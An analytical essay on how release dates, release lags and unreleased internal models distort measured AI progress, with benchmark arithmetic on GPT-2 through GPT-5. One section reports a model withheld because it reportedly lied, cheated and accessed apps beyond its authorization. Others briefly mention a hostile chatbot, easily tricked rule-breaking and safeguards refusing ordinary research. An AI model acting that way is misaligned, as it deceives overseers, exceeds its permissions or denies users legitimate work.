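GPT-2 shows how much mixing announcement and release dates can distort the apparent pace of progress between two models. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and published scores for its largest version, but released only the smallest, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. The full model belongs at February on a chart of what OpenAI could do and at November on a chart of what other researchers could run. The versions released in May and August belong at those dates, with their own lower scores.

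*Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models perform without reasoning step by step, dates GPT-2 to February 2019 and GPT-3 to May 2020, when OpenAI published the paper describing it. The two announcements were fifteen months apart. Someone who dated GPT-2 by its full release but GPT-3 by its paper would get an interval of less than seven months, which would make the same improvement in scores look more than twice as fast.

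### Models that never reach the public

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back in late September. The model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human assistance (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI said it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

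A frontier based on release dates leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI never released the model to the public. That is correct if the chart is meant to show what the public could use, but the chart can't show what OpenAI had in September.

The missing models probably aren't a random sample. If laboratories mostly hold back their strongest systems, the public frontier will fall further below the internal one as models become more dangerous. We can't tell from GPT-6.1 Astra whether this is happening, because OpenAI's stated objection was to the model's behaviour, not its capability.

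Unreleased models are also hard to add to a chart because they rarely have comparable scores. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and dates it to 8 May 2026, but has no ECI score for it. The same data includes an early version of Mythos Preview, but gives neither a date nor a score for it.

Laboratories can also keep a model private and release a weaker version of it. One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to withhold their largest models and "distill" them into cheaper ones, training a smaller model to imitate the larger one. The cheaper model would have a public release date and public scores, but the laboratory would have had a more capable model before that date.

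General availability can be incomplete or temporary, too. Epoch AI dates Claude Fable 5 to 9 June 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from that summer, lists US export controls on Claude Fable among the measures that delayed public deployment. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* said the model's early public exposure was very brief, and other commenters reported that the safeguards refused some of their ordinary research work. Customers on 9 June may therefore have had a less useful model, and for less time, than a single point on a chart implies.

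### Is the gap between internal and public models growing?

*Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, that lag amounts to 3.5 to 7 points. With a six-month lag, the best internal model would be about as far above the public frontier as Muse Spark was below it. The estimate of the lag is a guess, and no systematic measurement seems to exist.

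In the known cases, the lag between internal use and public release hasn't grown steadily. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023, at least as long as most of the later lags that have been estimated. It says that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release, but gives no durations. According to *Model access for third-parties*, lags of a few weeks made little practical difference before 2026. But Anthropic deployed Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later, a delay that *Beware delaying public deployment* criticizes.

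Two long delays with shorter ones between them could mean that the lag is growing, or that it is usually short and occasionally very long. These are also the cases that attracted attention, and people are less likely to write about the delay when a model comes out two weeks after training.

The argument that lags will grow rests mostly on expected causes. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that governments will get more involved in release decisions and that more capable models will need more testing and stronger safeguards. Competition favors shorter lags, because laboratories need revenue and can speed up their own tests. The paper predicts that lags will grow overall and that, more likely than not, no laboratory will widely release an AI researcher better than humans until one of them has built superintelligence.

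Other researchers also tend to expect secrecy. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 participants clearly addressed whether laboratories would publicly deploy models capable of AI research. Ten expected laboratories to keep these models internal, four expected public deployment, and some thought the answer would vary by company. The sample is small and the question was about future models, so this is weak evidence about the present lag.

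The gap in capability could grow even if the delay in months stays the same. A three-month delay means a gap of 3.5 points when the frontier rises 14 points a year, and 7 points when it rises 28. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a forecast in which the best internal model of February 2029 speeds up software research by a factor of 84, while a model three months older speeds it up by a factor of 9. The forecast is speculative, but a constant delay produces a growing gap whenever progress accelerates.

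Better data would have to come from the laboratories. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) pointed out that the public learns about a model's capabilities around the time it is deployed externally, and knows little about systems that companies use only internally. New rules have helped a little. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a description of how each model has been used. Neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments or what they should make public.

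Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internally deployed models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They count any model that does important work inside the laboratory as internally deployed, even if customers can also use it, so a report would need to say which models were still unreleased. If reports included this and developers published the results, outsiders could plot an internal frontier with dates accurate to about three months.

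## Why do widely spaced releases look like steps when progress is steady?

A lab's best model may improve every week, but the public sees the improvement only on release days. If a lab gains 14 ECI points a year at a constant rate and releases one model a year, the public sees no change for twelve months and then a 14-point jump.

### From a line to a staircase

Suppose that a laboratory's capability grows at b points a year and that it releases a model every D years, as soon as the model is ready. By the time the next model comes out, the last one is D years out of date, so

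step = bD

Each model is on the trend line on its release date, so none is ahead of trend. The line runs through the tops of the steps. Averaged over time, the best public model is bD/2 below the line, or 7 points when releases are a year apart and progress is 14 points a year.

If n equally capable laboratories take turns releasing models at even intervals, a new model arrives every D/n years and the step shrinks to bD/n. Five laboratories that each release once a year would produce a step of 2.8 points every 73 days, while the field would progress at the same rate as with one laboratory.

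Laboratories that are far behind the leader don't smooth the steps as much. Suppose all five laboratories improve at the same constant pace, but one is six months ahead of the other four. After its yearly release, the first two rivals to release still score below it, so the record stands for 7.2 months. The third rival then raises the record by 1.4 points, the fourth by another 2.8, and the leader's next model by another 9.8.

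An uneven release lag also changes the height of a step. If the previous model had a lag of ℓ₁ and the new one has a lag of ℓ₂, the time between the ends of their training is D + ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, and

step = b(D + ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

If a laboratory releases a model once a year and its lag grows from two months to six, the step shrinks from 14 points to 9.3. If the lag later returns to two months, the next step is 18.7 points, twice as large.

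### Random dates and noisy scores

Real laboratories don't take turns, so suppose that the five laboratories together still release five models a year, but at random dates. The waits between releases then follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones. The average step is still 2.8 points, but one in ten is larger than 6.4. Over two years, or about ten releases, the largest step will average 8.2 points, which is equal to seven months of progress even though the underlying pace hasn't changed.

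Measurement error adds more apparent jumps. If each score has an independent error with a 90% range of ±3 points, the error in the difference between two scores has a range of ±4.2, which is more than the average step. Combining this error with random dates gives the following chances for a new model's measured gain over the one before:

| Measured gain | Share of releases |
|---|---|
| Negative | 23% |
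| At least 5.6 points (twice the average step) | 20% |
| At least 7 points (half a year of progress) | 12% |

About one release in eight would therefore seem to deliver half a year of progress at once. Comparing each model with the trend line instead of its predecessor removes the effect of uneven gaps between releases, because the line keeps rising during each gap, but it doesn't remove the measurement error.

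### Who held the top spot, and for how long

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead from then until June 2026, and Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. A lead as long as GPT-4's could mean that it was unusually far ahead or that few rivals were close enough to catch up in that time, and the length of the lead doesn't show which.

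Since then, the record has risen in steps, with several laboratories setting new highs. The sixteen leads that had ended by 23 April 2026 lasted 49 days on average, long enough for 1.9 points of progress at 14 points a year. The median was also about seven weeks, so the timing was more regular than in the random model. With the same average, that model would give a median of 34 days, and the longest of sixteen leads would typically last more than five months. One likely reason for the regularity is that OpenAI set most of the records and spaces out its own releases.

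The six changes of leader after GPT-5 give a closer look at the sizes of the steps:

| New leader | Days since the last change | Gain expected at 14 points a year | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The gains total 11.3 points, close to the 9.9 expected from steady progress. The individual gains don't follow the waits. The longest wait came before the smallest gain, and the correlation between the two columns is slightly negative (−0.2). This is unsurprising when steps of one to three points have errors of several points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the error bars, such as GPT-5 Pro's half-point gain.

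A single laboratory's position rises and falls much more than the frontier does. Every month without a release puts it another month behind a steadily rising line, and a release wins back some or all of the distance at once. Anthropic's position in the first half of 2026 shows the pattern. The figures are points behind the best score from any laboratory:

| Anthropic release | Date | Deficit just before | Deficit just after |
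|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Anthropic would have looked more than four months behind on 4 February and level two days later, but neither check would have shown much about how fast it was improving. Google, by contrast, went from 0.8 points behind after releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro in February to 6.2 points behind by June, because it had released nothing with a higher score.

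### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI's numbered models are a good test of the staircase explanation because they came out years apart and each was supposed to be a new generation. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's 50% time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second ratio is smaller, but the wait before GPT-5 was also shorter, so the difference doesn't indicate a slowdown.

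The horizon grew 36-fold in the 33.5 months between the GPT-3 paper and GPT-4. That is log₂ 36, or 5.2, doublings, so the horizon doubled every 6.5 months. It grew 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, in the 28.8 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doubled every 6.2 months. Both doubling times are close to the long-run average of 196 days, or 6.4 months.

The match no longer holds after METR's revision. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed the software that runs them. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

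| Estimates | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36-fold, doubling every 6.5 months | 25-fold, doubling every 6.2 months |
| Revised | 23-fold, doubling every 7.4 months | 61-fold, doubling every 4.9 months |

The revised figure for the first interval is unreliable because METR didn't run GPT-3 on the new tasks. The 23-fold increase compares GPT-3's old horizon of nine seconds with GPT-4's new one. If GPT-3's horizon had also fallen by 35%, the increase would still be 36-fold.

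The faster pace in the second interval is harder to explain away. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated recent horizons by varying amounts. Even if GPT-5's horizon is 20% shorter, the largest reduction METR reported for any recent model, the doubling time only lengthens to 5.1 months. The original estimate is still barely possible, because METR's confidence intervals imply an increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 of between 25-fold and 190-fold if the errors for the two models are independent.

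Dividing the total gain by the time between two releases also hides any change in pace between them. In the revised figures, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of five or six minutes on the new tasks, hardly longer than that of GPT-4, released fourteen months earlier. Nearly all the growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore came in the fifteen months before GPT-5's release, when the horizon doubled about every three months.

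### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in March 2024 that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, the two jumps were about equal on the original figures, but the jump to GPT-5 was larger on the revised ones. IEEE Spectrum reported that at the launch in August 2025, Altman called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path of AGI".

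GPT-5 was still poorly received. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected examples of the press coverage. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested progress was slowing down, the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

According to the article, people compared GPT-5 with models from the previous few months, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3. At launch, the forum user tdko listed METR's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. That 49% gain is 0.57 doublings, or one doubling every 197 days, compared with a long-run average of 196. Such a close match is luck, given how uncertain each horizon is, but GPT-5's gain over o3 was about what people should have expected after such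 a short wait.

The results are similar on the ECI. GPT-5 was a small improvement on the best recent models, scoring 2.9 points higher than o3. It was a huge improvement on GPT-4, scoring at least 20 points higher even if GPT-4's true score is at the top of its 90% interval. GPT-5 was also on trend, with a score of 150.0 when Epoch AI's frontier line stood at about 150.1 on launch day.

Saturated benchmarks also made the gain since GPT-4 look smaller. When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter which tests showed a shrinking improvement, he pointed to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a coding test. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The second gain is smaller in percentage points, but it could not have exceeded 33. It is larger as a proportional cut in failures, because GPT-4's failure rate was a third of GPT-3's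 and GPT-5's was a fifth of GPT-4's. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder coding test with more room to improve, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 65%.

Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 had causes other than capability. Platformer found the model clearly better than OpenAI's earlier ones at coding and creative writing, but reported that its launch and the decision to cut off access to GPT-4o immediately caused the largest user backlash in the company's history.

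Comparing GPT-5 with its newest rivals is reasonable for a customer choosing between products, and it can show whether OpenAI has retaken the lead. Obsolete goes too far when it says the comparison doesn't make much sense. The mistake was to treat the few months' gain it shows as a measure of two and a half years of progress.

OpenAI's choice of names contributed to the mistake. As Obsolete points out, the company could have called o3 "GPT-5" when it announced it in December 2024, and the name would probably have seemed deserved. The model released in August would then have been a routine update, even though its scores would have been the same.

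### Would more frequent releases help?

*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a magazine article from the week of GPT-5's launch, lists the models that OpenAI released after GPT-4, including GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. It describes a "downshift in the pace of innovation from giant leaps to incremental gains" across the industry, and also notes that competition has pushed companies to release smaller upgrades more often. More frequent releases are enough to explain the smaller gains, because they make each step smaller whether or not the pace of innovation has changed.

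Altman had argued for smaller steps more than a year earlier. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman asks whether there will be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman answers that "it all feels pretty continuous" to him, and Fridman replies that from the outside it feels like leaps. Altman says OpenAI releases models one after another, rather than building in secret until GPT-5, because he thinks AI and surprise don't go together and institutions need time to adapt. If people still see leaps, he says, perhaps OpenAI should release "even more iteratively", since its goal is not to have "shock updates", but he has no specific plan for doing so.

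His account of how progress felt from the inside fits the staircase model, but it is weak evidence because he gave no scores for the models between releases and had an interest in presenting OpenAI's approach as orderly. The arithmetic behind his proposal is sound, since releasing twice as often halves the average step. GPT-5 was a success by the standard of avoiding shocks.

Obsolete argues that small steps cause their own problem, because the media and the public now dismiss each improvement as trivial and lose sight of the total. In its example from safety testing, OpenAI concluded when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 that they might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with existing open-weight models. If each release is tested this way against the one before, marginal increases can add up to a large one, as five steps of 2.8 points add up to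 14, without any single release failing.

A fixed reference point would solve this problem under any release schedule. Comparing each new model with the best one from two years earlier shows the accumulated gain, even if no single release was surprising.

### Some steps are real

All of this assumes that capability grows smoothly inside laboratories, which there is good reason to doubt. New computing clusters are several times larger than the old ones, so training runs grow in jumps. Laboratories also discover new methods, and a successful one can improve a model a great deal within weeks.

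The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took more than seven times as much compute as training GPT-5. But this very large training run didn't produce a visible step at the frontier. Grok 4's ECI score was 147.1, the same as o3's twelve weeks earlier and lower than GPT-5's a month later. Epoch AI marks both compute estimates as speculative, and xAI may have used its compute less efficiently.

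There is better evidence that new methods cause jumps. The best ECI score rose from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 142.7 for o1 in December, as OpenAI introduced reasoning models. That is a gain of 12.7 points in 180 days, compared with 6.9 at a steady 14 points a year. Using the bottom of o1's 90% interval, the gain is still 10 points. Growth was then slightly slower than usual, with a gain of 7.3 points in the 233 days from o1 to GPT-5, compared with an expected 8.9.

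DeepSeek gained 6.6 points by turning V3 into the reasoning model R1, which it released 25 days later. This is closer to a controlled comparison, because steady progress would have added only one point in that time. The release dates exaggerate the speed, since DeepSeek could have been developing the method for months, but the gap between releases was too short for ordinary progress to look like a step.

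Reasoning was probably a real step, but it did not happen all at once. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and o3 set another record in April 2025, so the gains from reasoning reached the public over at least seven months.

### Telling the two apart

Intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model that laboratories save during training, would provide the most direct evidence. If a laboratory published dated scores for its best internal model every month, outsiders could see whether capability had climbed steadily between two releases or stayed flat and then jumped. Public versions released in between are a poor substitute. METR's revised time horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the 3.5 minutes for the March version. OpenAI may have made no progress in those eight months, or it may have used its progress to make the model cheaper and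 kept stronger ones in development.

Rivals' models also help to fill the gap between one laboratory's releases. If the whole field is improving steadily, a rival's model released between two of that laboratory's models should also score between them. Grok 4 did this on the time horizon. It came out between o3 and GPT-5, and its horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes was between theirs and close to the roughly two hours that steady growth from o3 would have produced. If a step is real, rivals should stay near the old level until they adopt the new method, and then improve quickly. DeepSeek's jump from V3 to R1 fits this pattern. But the test needs several laboratories of similar strength. In 2023, rivals failed to match GPT-4 for a year, which could have been because the step was real or because they had started late.

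A third way to test for steady progress is to check whether longer waits between releases bring proportionally larger gains. The GPT generations can't settle this on their own because the two waits were nearly the same length. The original figures would look much the same if OpenAI had gained about five doublings from every generation regardless of how long it took. o3 provides a much shorter wait for comparison. The wait from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 7.8 times as long as the wait from o3 to GPT-5, and the gain in doublings was 8.1 times as large on the original figures and 7.2 times as large on the revised ones. This is what we would expect from steady growth, at least on average over the period.

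The close match is weaker evidence than it appears. METR says its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, which is more than GPT-5's gain over o3. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the time horizons show a trend over several years but can't reliably separate models that are closer together. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and called the result "an on-trend improvement" on GPT-5. But the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which is consistent with anything from a large decline to more than a doubling.

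The ECI has the same problem on a smaller scale. The difference between two scores has an error of ±4.2 points. At 14 points a year, expected progress takes about three and a half months to exceed that error, but the lead changes every seven weeks. Models released a year apart are much easier to compare, because the expected gain is more than three times the error.

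## Did GPT-4 jump ahead of trend?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it led the ECI for almost a year. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 was ahead of trend under every reasonable baseline, by six weeks to fifteen months. On HumanEval, a coding test, the same baselines place it anywhere from seven months behind trend to eight months ahead.

### When did OpenAI have GPT-4?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the end of training. The release lag was therefore between 6.4 and 7.4 months, depending on the day in August.

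OpenAI has given two figures for how much of that time it spent on safety. The first version of the system card, published with the technical report, mentioned eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. A later version gives six months, as does the launch announcement, *GPT-4*, which mentions "6 months iteratively aligning" the model.

Eight months before 14 March is mid-July, so eight months is longer than the lag. Perhaps OpenAI counted calendar months, since August to March inclusive makes eight. Or it may have included work from before training ended, since the announcement describes safety efforts "from the beginning of training", such as filtering the data. Either explanation is consistent with the August date.

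It's less clear what OpenAI had finished in August. When the system card came out, some readers weren't sure whether the released model was the August one or whether OpenAI had trained it further.

Further training is much more likely. The system card describes OpenAI as "iteratively improving the model" after August, and the announcement credits lessons from ChatGPT, which launched on 30 November. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023) report in *GPT-4 Technical Report* that they ran a biology olympiad exam on a version from 16 December 2022, and most of the other exams on versions from late February and 1 March 2023. "Finished training" therefore probably meant that pre-training was over.

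The remaining question is when OpenAI had a version fit for customers. Microsoft began using GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot in February 2023, about five weeks before the release, and the chatbot was sometimes hostile, telling one person, "You have not been a good user." Some observers took this as a sign that no well-behaved GPT-4 had existed in 2022. Others thought that by November 2022 OpenAI could have fine-tuned GPT-4 about as well as the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, which was easy to trick into breaking its rules. Skeptics replied that poor fine-tuning does less harm in a weaker model, because it isn't coherent enough to persist in bad behavior.

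Bing is weak evidence either way, because it shows what Microsoft was willing to launch and not the best version OpenAI had.

Achiam and colleagues found that post-training barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of their exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Their scores on standard benchmarks come from the pre-trained model. Plotting these scores at August 2022 is therefore legitimate, unlike plotting the released o3's score at the date when OpenAI announced a different version.

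One exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test. The large improvement came with post-training, so it should be dated later than the pre-trained model.

Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* that access to GPT-4 at first required a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription or a place on a waitlist. Since anyone could buy the subscription, 14 March is a fair date for general availability, but only for text. OpenAI was still testing image input with a single partner, so GPT-4's scores on image tasks don't belong on a March chart of what customers could use.

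### Three comparisons

Achiam and colleagues compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, with the best language model from any other laboratory, and with the best outside system of any kind, including those tuned for a particular benchmark. Here are the gains, in percentage points, on five of their seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Gain over GPT-3.5 | Gain over best outside language model | Gain over best outside system |
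|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | +16.4 | +15.7 | +11.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 67.0 | +18.9 | +40.8 | +1.2 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | +34.9 | +33.2 | +4.7 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | +16.8 | +10.1 | −7.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 95.3 | +9.8 | +11.1 | +9.7 |

The choice of column makes almost no difference on HellaSwag, but on HumanEval it determines whether GPT-4 counts as a huge advance or hardly an advance at all.

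GPT-4's 40.8-point gain on HumanEval is over PaLM, a general-purpose Google model that scored 26.2%. The column leaves out OpenAI's own models, and GPT-3.5 had already scored 48.1%. GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, the best earlier language model from any lab, was 18.9 points.

The 1.2-point gain is over CodeT, a July 2022 method that scored 65.8%. CodeT has a language model, in this case GPT-3.5, write many candidate programs and tests for them, then uses the tests to choose a program. So the best "outside" system was OpenAI's own earlier model with extra steps. According to the CodeT paper, those steps added 18.8 points, about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

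GPT-4 had no such help and would presumably also have scored higher with CodeT. The 18.9-point gain is the better measure of how much OpenAI's model improved. The best available coding system improved by 1.2 points on the day GPT-4 was released, at least until someone combined GPT-4 with a method like CodeT.

DROP is the only one of the seven benchmarks on which GPT-4 lost to a specialised system. On GSM-8K, OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pre-training data. It also had GPT-4 reason step by step before answering, but the table doesn't list that method for GPT-3.5. Some of GPT-4's 34.9-point gain over GPT-3.5 may therefore come from the test conditions.

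*GPT-Fathom* (2023) criticises this practice of comparing scores from different papers without consistent settings and prompts, and retests OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 under the same conditions. Even carefully repeating one test can change the gap. One developer who re-ran HumanEval in May 2023 got about 73% for GPT-4 and about 62% for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, which makes the gap about 11 points instead of 19.

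MMLU is the cleanest of the five for this purpose, because OpenAI's table gives every model's score with five worked examples in the prompt.

### From gains to months

A trend line needs at least two earlier models, and GPT-3 can serve as the first. It scored 43.9% on MMLU in the benchmark's original 2020 tests and solved none of the HumanEval problems. Extending a straight line from GPT-3 through a later model gives an expected score for GPT-4.

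The later model in the last two rows below is the best outside system. For HumanEval, this is CodeT whether GPT-4 is dated to August 2022 or March 2023. For MMLU, the March baseline uses Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training in following instructions. Google didn't publish Flan-PaLM until October 2022, so the August baseline has to use PaLM itself, from April 2022.

| Second model in the baseline | GPT-4 dated to | Months ahead on MMLU | Months ahead on HumanEval |
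|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, dated to November 2022 | March 2023 | +15.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-3.5, dated to March 2022 | March 2023 | +1.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5, dated to March 2022 | August 2022 | +8.5 | +3.4 |
| Best outside system | March 2023 | +5.5 | −7.3 |
| Best outside system | August 2022 | at least +8.7 | −0.4 |

The August rows use the middle of the month. PaLM's MMLU score isn't in OpenAI's table, but it can't have been above 70.7%, because that was still the highest score for a language model from outside OpenAI without special tuning when GPT-4 came out. That score belongs to U-PaLM, another descendant of PaLM from October 2022. If PaLM scored less than 70.7%, GPT-4's lead is larger.

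GPT-4's lead over the trend depends most on the date used for GPT-3.5. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 announcement that it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago", or around March 2022, as a test run for its new training system. Most people first used it through ChatGPT, from the end of November. Using the March date instead of the November one makes the trend line steeper and gives it a full year to rise before GPT-4's release, rather than less than four months. On MMLU, this reduces GPT-4's lead from 15.5 months to 1.5.

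Neither date is quite right. CodeT was using a GPT-3.5 model by July 2022, so November is too late for the whole family. But the table lists the model that scored 70.0% on MMLU only as "GPT-3.5", and it may be a later version than the one from March. The second row also compares a training date with a release date, which understates GPT-4's lead because the trend line has seven more months to rise than it would between two training dates.

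Each of these lines is drawn through only two points, so there is no scatter to estimate an error from. The lines also can't hold indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. The line through CodeT would reach 100% on HumanEval in the late summer of 2023, so GPT-4's seven-month deficit against that line is probably too large.

### Rivals have training dates too

If we date GPT-4 to August 2022, it comes before Flan-PaLM, and its margin over the best published MMLU score widens from 11.2 points to at least 15.7. However, this comparison is inconsistent because it dates GPT-4 by when OpenAI finished training it and Google's models by when Google published its papers.

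Google may well have had Flan-PaLM by August. It had published PaLM in April, so it had only the additional training and the tests left to do before October. If Flan-PaLM existed by August, it belongs in a baseline that uses training dates, and GPT-4's margin goes back to 11.2 points.

The same correction increases GPT-4's lead in months only if its lag of about seven months was longer than usual. Its 5.5-month lead on MMLU grows to 10.5 months if the two earlier models had lags of two months, but stays at 5.5 months if they also had lags of seven.

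Some evidence suggests the earlier lags weren't short. One researcher recalled that OpenAI had stopped training GPT-3 around December 2019, five months before the paper, but that date isn't documented, and there is no comparable evidence for Flan-PaLM. The August date alone therefore can't show that GPT-4 was further ahead than its release date suggests.

### Should the frontier include models that nobody could use?

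DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM had published scores in the spring of 2022, but the public couldn't use them. Flan-PaLM also had published scores but no public access. Labs now usually offer a strong model to customers when they publish its scores or soon afterwards, so whether the baseline includes unavailable models matters more for GPT-4 than for most later releases.

Including Google's models makes sense if the question is whether the best AI in the world improved faster than expected. Google had already trained and tested them, so leaving them out would make GPT-4 look more exceptional than it was. On MMLU, GPT-4's gain over the previous best model would rise from 11.2 points (over Flan-PaLM) to 16.4 (over GPT-3.5).

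The main objection is that outsiders couldn't check the scores. They had to rely on the makers' choice of benchmarks and prompts, and couldn't run the models on new tests. This is also a problem for any index that combines many benchmarks, because a model that only its maker can run will have few scores to include.

If the frontier includes only models available to customers, comparing GPT-4 with earlier models from all labs is almost the same as comparing it with OpenAI's own earlier models. Rivals did sell access to language models before 2023. AI21, for example, released Jurassic-1 in 2021, but one close observer of the field couldn't recall anyone calling it noticeably better than GPT-3. He thought the companies with competitive models were keeping them private.

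On HumanEval, by contrast, GPT-4's gain over the best competing system is 1.2 points whether or not unavailable models are excluded. That system, CodeT, used a model that people outside OpenAI could already run, so it belongs in the frontier either way.

The date used for GPT-4 has to match the choice of comparison models. Outsiders learned what PaLM could do when it was published, and the equivalent date for GPT-4 is 14 March 2023, when OpenAI published its scores. OpenAI also released GPT-4 that day, so the same date suits a frontier of available models. The August training date is right only for a chart of what laboratories had privately, which would also need training dates for PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

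### Was GPT-4 a surprise to OpenAI?

A trend can also be plotted against training compute instead of date. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results from much smaller models trained with the same methods. According to the announcement, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next word, from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. It also predicted the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval from models trained with 1,000 times less compute.

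Against this baseline, GPT-4 was on trend. This is consistent with its lead on MMLU, because a model can perform as expected for its compute and still be ahead of the trend by date if its maker increased compute faster than usual. Outsiders couldn't test this explanation at the time because, as Guzman noted, OpenAI withheld technical details, including the number of parameters.

OpenAI's forecasts didn't cover every task. One example is "hindsight neglect", which tests whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds instead of its outcome. It was a winner in a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. This broke the previous trend, although the competition had picked the task because that trend was unusual.

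Some outsiders thought GPT-4 was late. GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 by fifteen months, and another such interval would have put GPT-4 in late summer 2021. It came out about a year and a half later. One forecaster had expected it in 2021 and said it had fallen short of expectations in that sense. Another observer thought it looked like the obvious successor to GPT-3 that people could have predicted in 2020, and was puzzled that three years of work hadn't produced more.

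METR's time horizons fit this less dramatic view. The original estimates put GPT-4 on the long-run trend, and the revised ones put it perhaps four months behind. But that trend also includes GPT-4 and many later models, so nobody could have made this judgement in March 2023.

### How much of the lead is certain?

In OpenAI's table, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 and the best outside language model on all seven benchmarks. Dating GPT-4 to August instead can only remove competing models from the comparison. GPT-4 also leads on MMLU under every baseline, although the size of that lead depends heavily on dates that OpenAI and Google never published.

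The ECI can't be used to measure the size of GPT-4's lead over the trend, because Epoch AI's list of models that have led the index starts with GPT-4, so there are no earlier record-holders to extrapolate from. But GPT-4 scores far above LLaMA-65B, which Meta released less than three weeks earlier. LLaMA-65B scores 109.7, which is 11 points below the bottom of GPT-4's 90% interval (120.8 to 130.1).

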